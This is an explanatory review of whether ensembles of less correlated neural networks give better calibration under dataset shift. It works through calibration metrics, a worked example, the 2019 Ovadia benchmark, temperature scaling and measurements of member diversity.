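# Do less correlated ensemble members give better calibration under dataset shift?

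## Ensembles, calibration and dataset shift

An ensemble is a group of separately trained machine learning models, called members, whose predictions are averaged. Similarly, a patient might ask three doctors how likely a lump is to be harmless and average their answers. An ensemble's average prediction is usually more accurate than a typical member's because the members do not all make the same mistakes.

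Many models attach a probability to each answer. An image classifier, for instance, assigns a probability to each class in a fixed list and predicts the most probable class. That class's probability is the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy over many predictions. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated at 70% if it stays dry on seven in ten of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of dry weather. A model is over-confident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy, and under-confident when its confidence is lower.

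Neural networks tend to be over-confident. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared an old 5-layer image network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They traced part of the problem to training, because a large network that already classifies nearly every training example correctly can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident.

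Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, met such a shift in 2020. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts from one widely used model as COVID-19 arrived. From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients fell 35%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses reported too many. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker on average because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery. Some of the extra alerts may therefore have been right, but staff had no quick way to tell. Shift is a practical problem because a score that people learned to interpret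 on one population may mean something else on another.

Ideally, a model's confidence would fall in step with its accuracy as the data moved further from its training data. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested several methods against this ideal, and ensembles did best at the larger shifts. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, describe and dispute a popular explanation based on the differences between members. On this explanation, shared training data keeps the members' predictions similar on familiar inputs, but little constrains them on unfamiliar inputs, so they should diverge and their average should become less certain. If that is right, members whose errors are less correlated should give better calibration under shift, and engineers should try to make members differ. But diversity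 may play no special role. Averaging may help only because it lowers confidence, which simpler methods can also do, or a single larger network may do just as well.

Most of the evidence concerns deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* as a simple way to get well-calibrated probabilities. They train several copies of a neural network, typically five, on the full training set and average their probabilities. Each copy starts from different random weights and sees the examples in a different order. Their rationale came from the statistician Leo Breiman, who had bounded the error of a forest of decision trees by the strength of the trees and the correlation between them. Training each network on its own random sample of the data, a standard way to make trees differ, hurt performance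 in their experiments, and random starts were enough. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. They tested shift with images from classes absent in training. No answer is correct for such images, so calibration has no meaning there, and the test doesn't show how ensembles behave when the classes stay the same and the images change.

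### Scoring a probability

Let an ensemble have $M$ members and a task have $K$ classes. For an input $x$, member $m$ outputs a list of $K$ probabilities, $p_m(x)$, that sum to 1. The ensemble's prediction is the plain average:

$$\bar p(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(x)$$

Nobody can check calibration on a single prediction, so researchers group predictions of similar confidence into $B$ bins, often 15, and compare confidence with accuracy inside each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size:

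$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of test inputs, $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$, and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ are the accuracy and the average confidence in that bin. An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence differs from accuracy by ten percentage points on average. Because ECE takes the absolute value of each difference, an over-confident model and an under-confident one can have the same ECE.

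Two other scores work on one prediction at a time, and researchers then average them over the test set:

$$\mathrm{Brier}(p,y) = \sum_{c=1}^{K}(p_c - t_c)^2 \qquad\qquad \mathrm{NLL}(p,y) = -\log p_y$$

In these formulas $y$ is the true class, and $t_c$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other. The Brier score is the squared distance between the prediction and the truth, and it never exceeds 2. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) depends only on the probability that the model gave to the true class. It grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so a few confident errors can dominate it. Lower is better for both. Ovadia and colleagues and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues divide the Brier score by the number of classes, but Abe and colleagues do not. On ImageNet, a divided score of 0.000317 and an undivided score of 0.317 describe the same performance.

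A model can have an ECE of zero without telling one input from another, but the Brier score and the NLL penalise this. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town. One forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every day. Her confidence in a dry day is always 70%, and it is dry 70% of the time, so her ECE is zero. A second forecaster announces a 90% chance on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% and 10% of those days respectively. His ECE is also zero, but his forecasts distinguish likely wet days from likely dry ones. He has a lower, and so better, Brier score (0.18 against 0.42) and NLL (0.33 against 0.61). Ovadia and colleagues and Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, both warn that a model that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated.

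The Brier score differs between the two forecasters because it measures more than calibration. It equals the uncertainty of the outcome, minus resolution, plus a penalty for miscalibration. Resolution is higher when predictions move away from the overall frequency and outcomes move with them. In the rainy town the uncertainty is 0.42 and the miscalibration penalty is zero for both forecasters, but resolution is 0.24 for the skilled one and zero for the lazy one. An improvement in the Brier score may therefore come from better calibration, better resolution, or both.

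### Measuring how much members differ

Researchers call an ensemble diverse, or its members decorrelated, when the members give different predictions for the same inputs. The simplest measure is the disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which two members pick different classes. With $f_1(x)$ and $f_2(x)$ as the classes that they pick, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[f_1(x_n)\neq f_2(x_n)\right]$$

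where the bracket counts 1 if the classes differ and 0 if they match. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, used this measure to compare ways of producing members.

The disagreement rate ignores the probabilities behind the choice. If one member gives a class 0.6 and another gives it 0.9, they do not disagree at all by this count. The variance between members does register the difference. It averages the squared distance from each member's prediction to the ensemble's:

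$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\left(p_{m,c}(x)-\bar p_c(x)\right)^2$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) serves the same purpose with entropy, a measure of how widely a prediction spreads its probability, $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share. The divergence is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the members' average entropy:

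$$\mathrm{JSD}(x) = H(\bar p(x)) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m(x))$$

The variance and the JSD are both zero when all members output identical probabilities, and positive otherwise. Rearranging the last formula shows that part of an ensemble's uncertainty is the uncertainty its members already express, and the rest is their disagreement.

### What diversity guarantees

For the Brier score, the benefit of diversity is a matter of algebra. Take one input and write $t$ for the list of zeros with a 1 at the true class. Each member's error splits into its distance from the ensemble and the ensemble's distance from the truth:

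$$p_m - t = (p_m - \bar p) + (\bar p - t)$$

Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term contains the average of $p_m - \bar p$, which is zero by the definition of $\bar p$. What remains is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{Brier}(p_m,y) - \mathrm{Brier}(\bar p,y) = \mathrm{Var}(x)$$

The ensemble's Brier score is lower than its members' average by exactly the variance among their predictions, for every input and true label. The main text of Abe and colleagues reverses the left side of this identity, which would make ensembles worse than their members, but the derivation in their appendix gives the correct sign.

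The identity compares an ensemble's Brier score with the average score of its own members, and that average differs between ensembles with different members. Increasing the variance by making the members worse may therefore worsen the ensemble's score overall. The Brier score also mixes calibration with resolution, so an ensemble can get the full improvement from the variance and still be worse calibrated than its members.

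### Why averaging lowers confidence

What averaging does to calibration depends on what it does to confidence, and here too there is a firm result. Let $c^*$ be the class that the ensemble predicts. The ensemble's confidence is the average of the probabilities that the members give to $c^*$. No member can give $c^*$ more than it gives to its own favourite class, so

$$\max_c \bar p_c(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max_c p_{m,c}(x)$$

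The maximum is a convex function, so an ensemble's confidence (its highest averaged class probability) is at most the average of its members' confidences on any input. The two are equal when all members give their highest probability to the same class. For example, members that give 0.6 and 0.9 to the same class average to 0.75, which is also their average confidence, so the variance between them does not lower the ensemble's confidence. Confidence drops when members predict different classes. If one member gives 0.9 to "cat" and 0.1 to "dog", and the other gives the reverse, the ensemble gives 0.5 to each.

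Wu and Gales state the inequality for groups of inputs on which the ensemble has similar confidence. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, work out the size of the effect for two-class tasks. They define a score that is zero for a model whose probabilities are all correct, positive for an over-confident model and negative for an under-confident one. Averaging lowers this score by the expected squared difference between the predictions of two members picked at random with replacement, so the score falls further when the members are less similar. This moves an over-confident group towards calibration but makes an already calibrated group under-confident.

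Less correlated members usually make an ensemble more accurate, because members with different errors can outvote each other's mistakes. If the ensemble is over-confident, this gain in accuracy and the drop in confidence both improve calibration.

### A worked example

Suppose an ensemble of three members classifies inputs into two equally common classes. Each member gives probability 0.9 to the class it picks but is right only 60% of the time, for either class. Dataset shift produces this sort of over-confidence.

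If the three members are perfectly correlated, they always agree, so their average is the same as any one member's prediction. Its confidence is always 0.9 and its accuracy is 0.60, which gives an ECE of 0.30, the same as for a single member.

If the members' errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and all three are wrong with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, so the vote is unanimous on 28% of inputs. On the rest, two members outvote the third, and the average probability for the winning class is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.63.

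| Vote | Share of inputs | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 28% | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Split | 72% | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

Weighting the gaps by the shares gives an ECE of 0.06, a fifth of its former value. Most of this reduction came from lower confidence, which fell on average from 0.90 to 0.71, while accuracy rose only from 0.60 to 0.65. Partial correlation gives results in between. If the members copy one another on half the inputs and err independently on the other half, the ECE is 0.18.

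The other measures change as the formulas imply. Two independent members disagree on 48% of inputs, and the variance between the three members averages 0.205. A single member has a Brier score of 0.66, worse than the 0.50 a model would get by always assigning 50% to each class. The independent ensemble scores 0.455, which is lower than its members' score by exactly the variance. About 0.17 of that improvement comes from calibration and 0.04 from resolution.

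The ensemble ends up close to calibrated partly because of the numbers chosen. Averaging lowers confidence by an amount that depends on how much the members disagree, and this need not match the amount by which they are over-confident. If the same members had been calibrated, the same disagreement would have made the ensemble under-confident, a risk that *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) still points out.

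Real networks fall between the copying members and the independent ones. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, trained image networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on the same kind of photographs with the heaviest level of artificial noise, blur and similar damage. A single network's accuracy fell from 94% on clean images to 56% on damaged ones, and its ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.323. A deep ensemble of four such networks had an ECE of 0.206 on the damaged images. Its accuracy was less than two points higher than the single network's, so most of the improvement must have come from lower confidence, as in the worked example. They also tested BatchEnsemble, which uses fewer parameters because its members share almost all their weights. Its members hardly differed, with a JSD of 0.008 against 0.176 for the deep ensemble,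 and its ECE of 0.308 was close to the single network's. These results fit the diversity explanation, but they would also be expected if any sufficiently strong reduction in confidence improved calibration, because the ensemble with more diverse members was also less confident.

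## The 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues

Much of the case for ensembles under dataset shift goes back to a benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues at Google and DeepMind. They compared seven ways of getting probabilities out of a neural network on six classification tasks, then tested them again on data unlike the training data. Earlier studies had tried such methods on inputs from classes not seen in training, but Ovadia and colleagues knew of no large comparison under dataset shift.

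### Methods and tasks

The baseline is a single network. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues had proposed for neural networks two years earlier, adjusts that network after training. The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score $z_c$ for each class, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same number $T$, the temperature:

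$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly across the classes and lowers confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises confidence. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Engineers pick the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on held-out data, which normally resembles the training data.

The other five methods average several predictions. The deep ensemble has 10 networks. Monte Carlo dropout uses one network and switches off a random set of its units at each pass. Ovadia and colleagues averaged 128 passes for the image networks. Stochastic variational inference learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value, and draws new weights for each prediction. Two variants reduce computation by applying dropout or variational inference only to the last layer. Ten networks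 need ten times the computation and storage of one. Dropout needs extra computation at prediction time but stores only one network, and temperature scaling adds almost no computation or storage.

| Task | Network | Change to the test data | Same classes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Small convolutional network | Rotation or translation | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | 20-layer residual network | 16 corruptions, 5 severities | Yes |
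| ImageNet | 50-layer residual network | 16 corruptions, 5 severities | Yes |
| Criteo (advert clicks) | Three hidden layers | Random replacement of categories | Yes |
| 20 Newsgroups (online posts) | Recurrent network | Posts from ten other newsgroups | No |
| Genomics (DNA sequences) | Convolutional network | 60 unfamiliar classes of bacteria | No |

The image corruptions come from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Their main set has 15 types in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), plus a few extra types. A program applies each type to ordinary test photographs at five severities without changing the labels. The types imitate effects such as sensor noise in poor light, frosted glass, fog and heavy JPEG compression. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 types at all five severities, which gave them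 80 corrupted copies of each test set. They trained their networks on clean images, augmented only with random flips and crops.

The Criteo data contain 37 million adverts, each described by 13 numbers and 26 categories, and the model predicts whether somebody will click. To create shift, Ovadia and colleagues replaced each category with a random one with some probability, which they raised to make the shift stronger. This roughly imitates categories appearing and disappearing over time.

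The shifted newsgroup posts and DNA sequences belong to classes absent in training, so calibration is not defined for them. Ovadia and colleagues instead checked whether the models became less certain on these inputs. Only the ensemble consistently did so on the newsgroup posts. The ensemble also did best on the DNA sequences, but when familiar and unfamiliar bacteria were mixed, fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence were correct. The evidence about calibration under shift therefore comes from the other four tasks, mainly the two sets of corrupted photographs.

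### Results on corrupted photographs

Each method has one ECE for each of the 80 corrupted test sets. Ovadia and colleagues report the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of each method's 80 values.

| ECE | CIFAR-10 lower | CIFAR-10 median | CIFAR-10 upper | ImageNet lower | ImageNet median | ImageNet upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
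| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational inference | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Last-layer variational | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.065 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

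The ensemble's advantage is clearest at the upper quartile of ECE. On CIFAR-10, its upper-quartile ECE is 0.110, compared with 0.174 for dropout and 0.180 for temperature scaling. At the median, the three are within 0.015 of one another, and dropout does slightly better than the other two. At the lower quartile, the ensemble has the highest ECE of the three. On ImageNet, the ensemble has the lowest ECE at the median, and its upper-quartile ECE is less than half that of dropout or temperature scaling.

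The quartiles pool all corruption types and severities, so an upper quartile doesn't describe any one severity, and two methods may reach theirs on different corrupted sets. Ovadia and colleagues also plot ECE separately for each severity and find the same pattern. Most methods have similarly low ECE under mild corruption, and the ensemble becomes better calibrated than the others as the corruption gets worse.

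A difference as small as 0.034 versus 0.037 means little. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) point out in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that ECE is a biased estimate of true miscalibration and that the bias can differ between models. The gaps at the upper quartile are many times larger.

The ensemble leads more uniformly on the Brier score and NLL, with the best value of both at every quartile on both image sets. Its median Brier score on CIFAR-10 is 0.299, against 0.349 for dropout, 0.392 for temperature scaling and 0.425 for the single network. On ImageNet the medians are 0.667 for the ensemble, 0.726 for temperature scaling, 0.733 for the single network and 0.754 for dropout. Dropout on ImageNet has less than half the single network's median ECE but a worse Brier score, presumably because its confidence moved closer to its accuracy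 while it lost some ability to tell one image from another. The ensemble improved on both counts. It was also the most accurate method under shift, a gain temperature scaling cannot match because it doesn't change the predicted classes.

The Brier scores in these tables are not divided by the number of classes, although the paper's formula divides them. With 1,000 classes, a divided score could not exceed 0.002, and the listed scores are higher. The tables also list the CIFAR-10 NLL quartiles in reverse order, with the highest values labelled as the 25th percentile and the lowest as the 75th. With the labels corrected, the ensemble's NLL is 0.342 at the lower quartile, 0.653 at the median and 1.543 at the upper quartile, and the single network's is 0.578, 1.120 and 2.356.

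Zamyatin and colleagues repeated the benchmark at a smaller scale on CIFAR-10, with an 18-layer network, four ensemble members and four dropout passes. They found much the same ordering of methods, and describe their results for the single network, dropout and the ensemble as close to those of 2019. On clean images, the ECE was 0.021 for dropout and 0.007 for the ensemble. Under the most severe shift, dropout's ECE reached 0.251, between those of the single network and the ensemble, although its accuracy was no lower than the ensemble's (57.8% and 57.5%).

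### Why temperature scaling fails at strong shift

Temperature scaling applies the same correction, chosen on clean data, to every input. For example, a two-class network might give 99% confidence to typical clean images and be right on 95.5% of them. A temperature of 1.5 would calibrate it by lowering its confidence to 95.5%. Heavy blur might then reduce its accuracy to 60% but its raw confidence only to 95%. The same temperature would lower that confidence to 88%, which is still 28 points too high. Calibrating the network on the blurred images would take a temperature of about 7.3. That would make it underconfident on the clean images, where its confidence would fall to 65%.

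This happened in the benchmark. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling reduced the single network's median ECE by about 60%, from 0.127 to 0.049, but its upper quartile by less than 40%, from 0.288 to 0.180. On ImageNet, it reduced ECE by about 30% at the median and 20% at the upper quartile, while the ensemble reduced it by more than two-thirds at both. An ensemble's confidence drops by a different amount on each input, so the correction can grow without refitting as the images get worse. This requires the members to disagree more on such images, as the popular explanation supposes.

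Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, tested whether the fault lies with the method or with the data used to fit it. They added Gaussian noise to the held-out images at ten random strengths, from none to enough to reduce the network to guessing, and fitted the temperature on these images. They then tested on other distortions, such as rotation, shear and zoom for CIFAR-10. For a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, the average ECE over all distortions was 0.202 without correction, 0.176 with a temperature fitted on clean images and 0.083 with one fitted on noisy images. For the older VGG19, the three figures were 0.323, 0.158 and 0.053.

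The results on ImageNet were less consistent. Noisy images gave a better temperature than clean ones for five of seven networks, but a much worse one for VGG19, whose ECE rose from 0.045 to 0.093.

These experiments are relevant to the rival explanation of why ensembles work. A single network has no members to disagree, yet adjusting a single temperature, tuned on suitably corrupted data, removed more than half of its calibration error on CIFAR-10. Much of the ensemble's advantage over temperature scaling in the 2019 benchmark may therefore come from a badly chosen temperature. However, engineers usually lack both suitable corrupted data and a guess about what kind of shift will come, and an ensemble needs neither.

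Ovadia and colleagues also applied temperature scaling only to the single network, not to the ensemble. Ashukha and colleagues argue that a fair comparison must scale every method, including ensembles, because the ranking can otherwise depend on the temperatures the networks happened to learn. In one of their ImageNet tests, plain deep ensembles had a better log-likelihood than ensembles that also averaged over randomly altered copies of each image, but the order reversed after temperature scaling. However, they tested only in-distribution data. Under strong shift, a temperature fitted on clean images would probably help an ensemble little, for the same reason that it helps a single network little. If the ensemble were under-confident on clean images, the fitted temperature would be below 1 and would worsen any over-confidence on damaged images.

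Some recent single networks behave similarly. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that three newer image networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, are under-confident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Temperature scaling corrected this well on clean images, cutting ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. Shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, so it moved the uncorrected networks towards calibration. For EVA, temperature scaling increased the ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 of ImageNet-C and by 0.034 at severity 5. These networks err in the opposite direction from those of 2019, but a correction learned on clean images still fails on badly damaged ones.

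The same weakness appears in other recent work. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-100-C, temperature scaling still improves calibration in many cases but does much worse under severe corruption, especially noise. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) found that neither temperature scaling nor deep ensembles could undo the loss of calibration in pretrained networks for satellite images.

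### Advert clicks and handwritten digits

On the benchmark's corrupted photographs, temperature scaling beat the uncorrected network at every quartile of ECE, Brier score and NLL. It made things worse on the advert-click data, where the ensemble's result was mixed. Two of the benchmark's authors, Jasper Snoek and Zachary Nado, nevertheless wrote in a January 2020 blog post that temperature scaling "often made things worse" on shifted data.

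| Criteo | Single network | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of 10 | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 | 0.085 |
| ECE, upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.116 |
| Brier score, median | 0.385 | 0.391 | 0.366 | 0.373 |
| Brier score, upper quartile | 0.409 | 0.416 | 0.395 | 0.393 |
| NLL, median | 0.788 | 0.829 | 0.552 | 0.577 |

The ensemble was no better than the single network on ECE, and dropout was the best. But the ensemble was clearly better than the single network on Brier score and NLL. About a quarter of the adverts received a click, so a model that always predicted a 25% chance of a click would have a Brier score of about 0.38. At the median level of shift, the single network did no better than that, while the ensemble still did slightly better.

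A method can improve much more on NLL than on ECE because NLL is far more sensitive to extreme mistakes. ECE treats a 20-point gap on one input the same as 10-point gaps on two. A model that stops assigning near-zero probability to adverts that people then click will therefore lower its NLL a great deal, but may barely lower its ECE. Ovadia and colleagues split the Brier score into its parts and found that the ensemble had better reliability, the calibration part, than the other methods over most of the range of shift, but lost resolution fastest. Dropout overtook it on the total Brier score once more than about 60% of the categories were randomised.

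Variational inference failed on this task, with an ECE of 0.254 and a Brier score of 0.512 at all three quartiles. A model that predicted "no click" with near certainty for every advert would get about the same scores.

On the handwritten digits, however, variational inference did better than the ensemble. Ovadia and colleagues rotated or translated the images by increasing amounts, and all the methods lost accuracy at about the same rate. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the unaltered digits but by far the best Brier score at large shifts. It had the lowest confidence of any method, and its confident predictions were wrong much less often than those of the other methods.

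Nobody fully explained why variational inference did well on the digits and poorly elsewhere. One reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, the conference where the paper appeared, asked about this in the published reviews. Ovadia and colleagues answer in part that the method is hard to make work on larger tasks. To train it on CIFAR-10, they had to restrict it to one layer in each block of the network and remove batch normalisation, a standard component that stabilises training, and they report no full version for ImageNet. Its weaker results on those tasks may reflect training difficulties more than the idea itself. They warn that the ranking of methods on the digits does not carry over to the other datasets, so the digits are weak evidence against ensembles. The digit results do show that an ensemble need not be the best calibrated method when its members' average remains too confident.

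### Network size and ensemble size

The NeurIPS reviewer who asked about the digits also asked whether the ensemble did better only because ten networks have ten times as many weights as one. To check, Ovadia and colleagues trained versions of the single network and the dropout network on CIFAR-10 with twice as many filters, the small pattern detectors that make up each layer of an image network. Under medium to high shift, these larger networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated than the ordinary ones.

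This control is useful but limited. Doubling the number of filters in every layer roughly quadruples the number of weights, because each filter has weights for every filter in the layer before it. The wider network therefore has about as many weights as an ensemble of four networks, whereas the benchmark's ensembles had ten members. The comparison also covers only one network design on one dataset. It makes extra weights alone a less likely explanation for the ensemble's advantage, but a network matched to the ensemble in size or accuracy might still do as well. Later studies tested this directly.

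The second experiment varied the number of members, up to 50, on images with increasing blur. The Brier score went on improving, but most of the gain came with the first five. The identity from the previous section explains why. It gives the ensemble's improvement over its average member as the variance among the members' predictions. Suppose every member is an independent result of the same random training procedure, and let $\sigma^2(x)$ be the variance that an infinitely large ensemble would have on input $x$. The expected variance among $M$ members is then

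$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}_M(x)\right] = \left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)\sigma^2(x)$$

Five members therefore get 80% of the largest possible improvement in the Brier score, ten get 90%, and fifty get 98%. Similarity between members doesn't change these fractions, because it affects only $\sigma^2(x)$, the total improvement available. Fifty nearly identical networks would still get 98% of that total, but the total would be tiny. Ovadia and colleagues saw the same levelling off beyond about five samples for dropout and variational inference, whose predictions also come from random draws.

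The ensemble-size result cannot show whether the members were diverse, because the curve would flatten in this way for any ensemble. Ovadia and colleagues report no disagreement rate, variance or Jensen–Shannon divergence between members, on clean or corrupted images, and they did not compare ensembles of more similar and less similar networks. Their results establish that averaging ten independently trained networks gave better calibration than six alternatives on badly corrupted photographs. They leave open whether the cause was disagreement that grew with the shift or a fall in confidence that some other method could have produced. This uncertainty is clearest in the comparison with dropout. On CIFAR-10 the two methods had almost the same median ECE and separated only at the upper quartile. The cause of that separation is not established, because the study did not measure how much the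 ten networks disagree there, or how much 128 dropout passes through one network do.

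## Measuring how correlated ensemble members are

The diversity explanation depends on how much ensemble members disagree, which Ovadia and colleagues did not measure. Fort and colleagues measured it a few months later to find out why random starting weights alone are enough to make a good ensemble.

### Separate training runs and samples around one network

Training changes a network's weights step by step to lower its loss, much as a ball rolls downhill. The landscape has many valleys of similarly low loss, and the valley a network ends in depends on its starting weights. Fort and colleagues suspected that networks in different valleys make different predictions, and that dropout and variational inference only sample points within one valley, where the predictions are nearly the same.

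Comparing weights cannot show how correlated ensemble members are, because two networks with very different weights may compute the same function. For example, reordering a network's hidden units changes its list of weights but none of its predictions. Fort and colleagues also compared predictions. They trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and repeated some of the comparisons on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

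Snapshots of one network at different stages of training had similar weights and gave similar predictions. Networks from different random starts had almost unrelated weights, with a cosine similarity close to zero (proportional weights would have a similarity of 1). Their predictions also differed much more than those of the snapshots. The random start contributed more to these differences than the random order of the training examples, though both contributed.

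Fort and colleagues sampled variants of a trained network in four ways to imitate methods that work from a single network. They moved the final weights in random directions, switched off random units as dropout does, and drew new weights from two kinds of Gaussian fitted to the weights from the last steps of training. The diagonal Gaussian treats each weight separately, while the low-rank Gaussian follows the few directions in which the weights varied most. Some variants lay far from the original network in weight space, but their predictions stayed close to the original's. None came near the predictions of a separately trained network.

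Two further experiments tested whether networks must be trained separately to make different predictions. Earlier researchers had found curved paths between trained networks with no loss of accuracy along the way. Fort and colleagues followed such a path and found that the predictions changed along it, although the accuracy hardly did. They also tested a sampling method that repeatedly raises and lowers the training step size in order to visit several low-loss regions in one long run. Its samples were less diverse than separately trained networks on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

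### Plotting diversity against accuracy

Damaging a network is an easy way to make it disagree with others. On ten classes, a model that guesses at random disagrees with a 90%-accurate one on 90% of images, but it would be useless in an ensemble. Fort and colleagues therefore plotted diversity against accuracy for each sampled network. They measured diversity as the rate at which the network disagrees with a reference network, divided by its own error rate, because less accurate networks have more room to disagree.

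They added two curves for comparison. The upper one shows the disagreement between two networks whose predictions are uncorrelated. Suppose their accuracies are $a_1$ and $a_2$ on $C$ classes, and that wrong answers fall evenly on the wrong classes. The networks disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. When both are wrong, they disagree unless they happen to pick the same wrong class, which leaves a share $(C-2)/(C-1)$ of those cases:

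$$d = a_1(1-a_2) + (1-a_1)a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}$$

For two networks that are each 90% accurate on ten classes, this gives

$$d = 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{9} \approx 0.19$$

Two such networks would disagree on about 19% of images, which gives 1.89 when divided by the error rate of 0.1. The largest possible value is 2, because networks that never erred on the same image would disagree on 20% of images.

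The lower curve shows what happens when somebody takes the reference network's answers and changes a random share of them to other classes. If the reference has accuracy $a^*$ and the altered copy has accuracy $a$, the share changed is

$$d = \frac{(C-1)(a^*-a)}{C a^*-1}$$

An altered copy of a 90% accurate reference network disagrees with the reference on only 5.6% of images when the copy is 85% accurate. An uncorrelated network with the same 85% accuracy would disagree with the reference on 23%.

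For all three CIFAR-10 architectures, separately trained networks were accurate and diverse, while the variants sampled around one network became more diverse only by losing accuracy. The same held on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the gap widened with harder tasks and more powerful networks. The variants did better than the lower curve because sampling was more likely to change wrong answers than right ones.

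Even separately trained networks fell below the upper curve. *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification* (Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues, 2020) reports a normalised disagreement of 1.39 for four 20-layer networks on CIFAR-10. A single network of that design was 92.7% accurate, and uncorrelated networks of that accuracy would score 1.92. Some correlation is expected because a blurred or oddly cropped photograph is difficult for every network.

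Ensemble members would disagree more on damaged images simply by being wrong more often, so a higher disagreement rate doesn't prove that their errors have become less correlated. By the formula, if two networks fall to 56% accuracy on damaged images, uncorrelated predictions would differ on 66% of them instead of 19%.

### Disagreement as an explanation of the 2019 benchmark

Fort and colleagues next measured how diversity changes under shift. Using the 71%-accurate network, they drew five samples by each method and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between the samples on CIFAR-10-C at each severity. Separately trained networks had the highest JSD, and the gap between them and the other methods grew under shift.

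They also measured JSD on SVHN, a set of street photographs of house numbers. The networks were trained only on images of animals and vehicles, so every class they can predict is wrong and an ideal model would be unsure.

| Source of the five samples | JSD on SVHN |
|---|---|
| Separate training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one network | 0.155 |
| Snapshots within one training run | 0.153 |
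| Low-rank Gaussian | 0.087 |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.034 |

These values may be on a different scale from those in other studies. JSD equals the average divergence of the members' predictions from the ensemble's, as *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* sets out:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{c=1}^{K} p_{m,c}(x)\,\log\frac{p_{m,c}(x)}{\bar p_c(x)}$$

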